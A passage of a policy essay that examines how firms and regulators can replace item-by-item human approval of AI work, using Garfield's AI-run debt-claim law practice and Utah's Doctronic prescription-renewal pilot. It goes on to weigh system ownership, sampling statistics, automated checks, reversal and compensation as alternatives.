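The SRA relies on other safeguards for the law. The system can't propose case law, because the SRA considers this a high-risk area for language models. This limit doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake, so it should prevent the kind of error that embarrassed Sullivan & Cromwell. It barely restricts Garfield's work, since most small debt claims depend on an invoice and a few facts. A consulting firm could not sensibly set a similar limit by forbidding its system to cite studies.

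Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and Garfield must carry the minimum insurance that the SRA requires of every law firm. In a commentary for the Law Society of Scotland, Corsino San Miguel wrote that such a firm shifts legal knowledge from the practitioner to the system. The solicitors remain liable, and how much control they have depends on how they supervise the system, as it does with the unauthorised staff in *Mazur*.

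At the launch, Young said he was watching all the documents the system generated for live claims. He planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in them. The team had about 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister.

Garfield's record since then is good but small. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that users had started more than 600 claims in just over a year and Garfield had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for them. In Garfield's first win at trial, Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees and defeated a counterclaim. Garfield drafted the claim, the response to the counterclaim and four witness statements. A human barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case at a three-hour hearing.

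Accounts of the lawyers' role in this work differ. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reports that no lawyer oversaw the preparation for trial. Wooff (2026), in *A Spotter’s Guide to the AI Law Firm*, places Garfield among firms where qualified lawyers oversee the outputs. It is unclear whether Young has begun checking only a sample of the work. Six hundred claims in a little over a year is about eleven a week, so a small team of lawyers could probably still read everything. Garfield's results so far are therefore little evidence of how well it would do without full review.

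Young takes it as a compliment that the judge and the other side's lawyers made no comment on Garfield's papers. Their scrutiny is a useful check, but only on contested claims. If the debtor never replies, the court can enter judgment without a hearing, and the client may be the only person who has read the claim closely. A firm that samples work for review based on risk should include some of these easy cases.

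### Prescription renewals in Utah

A mistake in a prescription can do more harm than one in a debt letter. In January 2026, Utah began letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covered 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can't change a dose, start a new treatment or renew a controlled substance.

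The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system compares the prescription with a national database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can also send it to a physician.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It removes the approval step in three phases:

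- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, makes a similar argument that approval was often a formality. It says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Without the AI, then, some patients would have their prescriptions renewed by a doctor who doesn't ask them anything, or not renewed at all.

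The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. The system asks about symptoms, so it could discover this too, but only if the patient recognises and reports them. The ACP's objection is strongest where a patient's own doctor would have noticed something the patient didn't mention.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that nobody had consulted the board, and warned that patients who refill without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused a day later, reasoning in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was still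 reviewing every refill. That is a fair defence of the first phase, but the later phases remove this safeguard.

### The first results

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

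Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97 percent of the time.

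Out of 1,000 recommended renewals, a first physician would question 90, and a second would also decline to approve about 30 of those. In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the State of Utah told the medical board that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. But if the first physicians' doubts had been random, the second physicians would have shared only about 8 of the 90, so some of those doubts seem to have been about real features of the case. This doesn't show that 30 patients in 1,000 would have been harmed, since the AI may only have needed to ask another question.

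The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent evaluation. The system also leans towards caution, and physicians thought 31 percent of the cases it passed to them for clinical reasons didn't need their review. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but it would make the system somewhat different from the one the physicians reviewed, so Utah should probably then repeat at least some of the first phase.

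Utah has made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. This is an improvement, because 250 sound renewals of blood pressure pills are weak evidence that renewals of blood thinners will be sound. Doctronic also removed two drugs from its list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

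Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that in July the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still reviewing every case before release. The first term ran until October 2026, and the office may grant up to two one-year extensions. That month the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

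Utah's rules are tighter for pilots in which AI starts a new treatment. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription at first, and they must agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time before the pilot can move to later review. A severe adverse event returns the pilot to full physician review. This rule seems worth copying, because most plans for removing an approval step don't include a way to bring it back.

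### A name without a review

Every refill in Utah's pilots carries a licensed physician's name. The state's AI office says this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order". But under its agreement with Doctronic, the state will not discipline a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient.

The waiver is fair to the physician. Once physicians review only a sample, the named prescriber will never have seen most of the refills, and disciplining them for a refill they never saw would make them a moral crumple zone. But the waiver also leaves the prescriber's name with little meaning, because the person named neither made the decision nor faces discipline for it. The office also says the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the waiver.

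Utah has done more to ensure that someone is liable to a patient than that someone can explain what happened to them. Patients keep their right to sue, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or pay claims from its own funds. If the company is young, the second option may offer patients very little after one serious injury.

### Owning a system or a batch

A firm could instead make one person answerable for the whole system. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, propose that every AI agent have a one-page charter stating its purpose, its human owner, the data it may use, what it may and may not do, how the firm will measure its success and how to shut it down. They have not tested this framework in firms. They would let an agent handle standard cases alone once its results are stable, provided it passes every unusual case to a person. They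 advise against starting with hiring, pay, large payments or legal commitments.

The consulting firm's charter might let the system send clients a weekly summary of electricity prices without approval, but not a cost estimate that a client will use for a purchase. To write that rule, someone would have to think about the difference in advance, which is a way of exercising responsibility that a Friday approval doesn't require.

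Romanchuk and Bondar think this kind of ownership can return responsibility to a person if the organisation accepts some risk across all the outputs. They say that letting the system act on its own only makes the responsibility vacuum official.

Ownership can become as nominal as approval. An executive who owns thirty systems and sees a chart about each one every quarter is much like the partner with forty reports. A real owner should know roughly how often the system errs and what would make them turn it off. Turning it off may be harder than rejecting a report, because it could halt a large part of the firm's business. The owner needs the authority to do that without the sales department's agreement.

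An owner can also take charge of a batch, such as one night's invoices. They might compare the total with last month's and find that the system has billed everyone twice, but they would probably miss a single invoice with the wrong address.

### What a sample can reveal

The owner can learn the error rate only if someone checks some of the work. If a share p of all outputs is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, the chance that 300 outputs are all sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So a firm that checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no faults can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 1 percent.

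Even a 1 percent error rate may be a lot. A firm that issues 100,000 letters a year would issue 1,000 faulty ones.

Small samples usually miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 outputs, the chance that a check of 50 will include one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. The other 95 percent of the time, the owner sees a clean sample and may conclude that the fault doesn't exist. The firm would have to check about 3,000 outputs to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one with the fault.

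These figures hold only if the checker recognises every fault. If the checker recognises only half, as the clinicians did when looking for omissions in medical summaries, 300 apparently clean outputs show only that the error rate is below about 2 percent. The figures also hold only while the system and its work stay the same. When the developer updates the model, the firm has to start counting again.

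Suppose Doctronic reached the third phase and renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month, with physicians reviewing one in ten. If one renewal in 1,000 had a dangerous fault, the physicians would take five months on average to come across the first one, and by then about ten patients would have received a faulty renewal. This might be acceptable for an allergy tablet, but Utah's list also includes blood thinners such as apixaban.

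Sampling by risk does better. Garfield could check every claim above £5,000, every counterclaim and a few of the rest at random. It needs the random checks to find mistakes in cases nobody thought were risky.

The consulting firm can't rely on sampling, because it issues only 200 reports a year. Even if it checked every one, it would need eighteen months to reach 300, and by then it would be using a different AI model on different questions. Sampling suits large volumes of similar work. A firm that produces such work can learn more from sampling than from token approval of everything, because a reviewer with twenty documents to check can read them.

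### Automated checks, reversal and compensation

Unlike sampling, automated checks can stop a particular item. A program can block every renewal of a controlled substance, or every refill whose dose doesn't match the database, and it won't miss one through fatigue. Some software firms already let AI approve code changes below a risk threshold. But a check finds only the kinds of fault someone thought to specify, so no rule in Doctronic's system will detect a symptom the patient forgot to mention.

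A firm can also release work in a form it can take back. It might send a new kind of letter to 100 customers before sending it to 10,000, or hold each decision for a day so that the person affected can object. Reversal is an adequate substitute for human approval only if somebody notices the error in time and undoing it puts the person back where they were. A firm that sends a payment reminder to a customer who has already paid can apologise. Giving a patient a 30-day refill instead of a 90-day one limits how long they take the wrong drug, but it can't undo a haemorrhage in the first week.

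Firms also tend to overlook who has to undo an error. A debtor who never received the court papers can ask the court to cancel the judgment, but they have to find out about it, fill in forms and perhaps take a day off work, so many will just pay.

Insurance and compensation pay for an error without correcting it. Strict liability could extend compensation to errors that involved no carelessness, but if the firm's insurer excludes AI, there might be no money to collect. Compensation works best when the loss is purely financial and easy to prove. If the loss is also small, few people will bother to claim, so the firm should find the errors itself and send refunds. A firm also learns something about its faults from claims, but only after customers have been harmed.

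### Which work can do without an approver

Payment reminders and bookkeeping entries don't usually need a human's approval. Mistakes in them do little harm, the firm can reverse them, and the people affected want a correction more than an explanation. It should be enough for the firm to put a named person in charge, run automated checks, review a regular sample and give prompt refunds. If someone had to approve every item, they would probably do it without checking properly.

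Work that is usually harmless but occasionally dangerous needs different levels of review for different cases. Utah's AI office says it becomes less willing to test AI as the possible harm becomes more serious and harder to undo. On that principle, physicians could fairly soon review only a sample of allergy tablet renewals, but they should keep reviewing every blood thinner renewal for much longer. However, a patient who runs out of a blood thinner is also in danger, so an automatic 30-day renewal followed by a physician's review within a day or two might be safer than waiting for approval. To judge this, Utah would need evidence on how long patients now wait.

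Someone who is refused a loan, a job or medical care also has a claim to know why. A bank may be able to prove that its software wrongly refuses only one applicant in 200, but the applicant wants to know whether they were wrongly refused. They need someone who has looked at their case and can change the result. A sensible compromise is to let software approve requests but require a person to decide any refusal, as California's law on health insurers apparently does. Utah's pilot works similarly, since the AI passes doubtful refills to a physician. A prompt human review after the refusal may be enough if the person loses nothing while they wait, but someone should review the decision first if it would cut off their income or treatment.

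None of the substitutes is adequate for the bus report. The firm should certainly use a program that looks up every source. It would have caught the invented study, but it would have missed a real figure that the system had applied to the wrong type of battery. The city can't return the buses, and its residents are entitled to know why it bought them. A real approver also costs the least, relative to the fee, for this kind of work. If the city paid $300,000 for the report, a $2,000 day of checking would have cost less than 1 percent of that.
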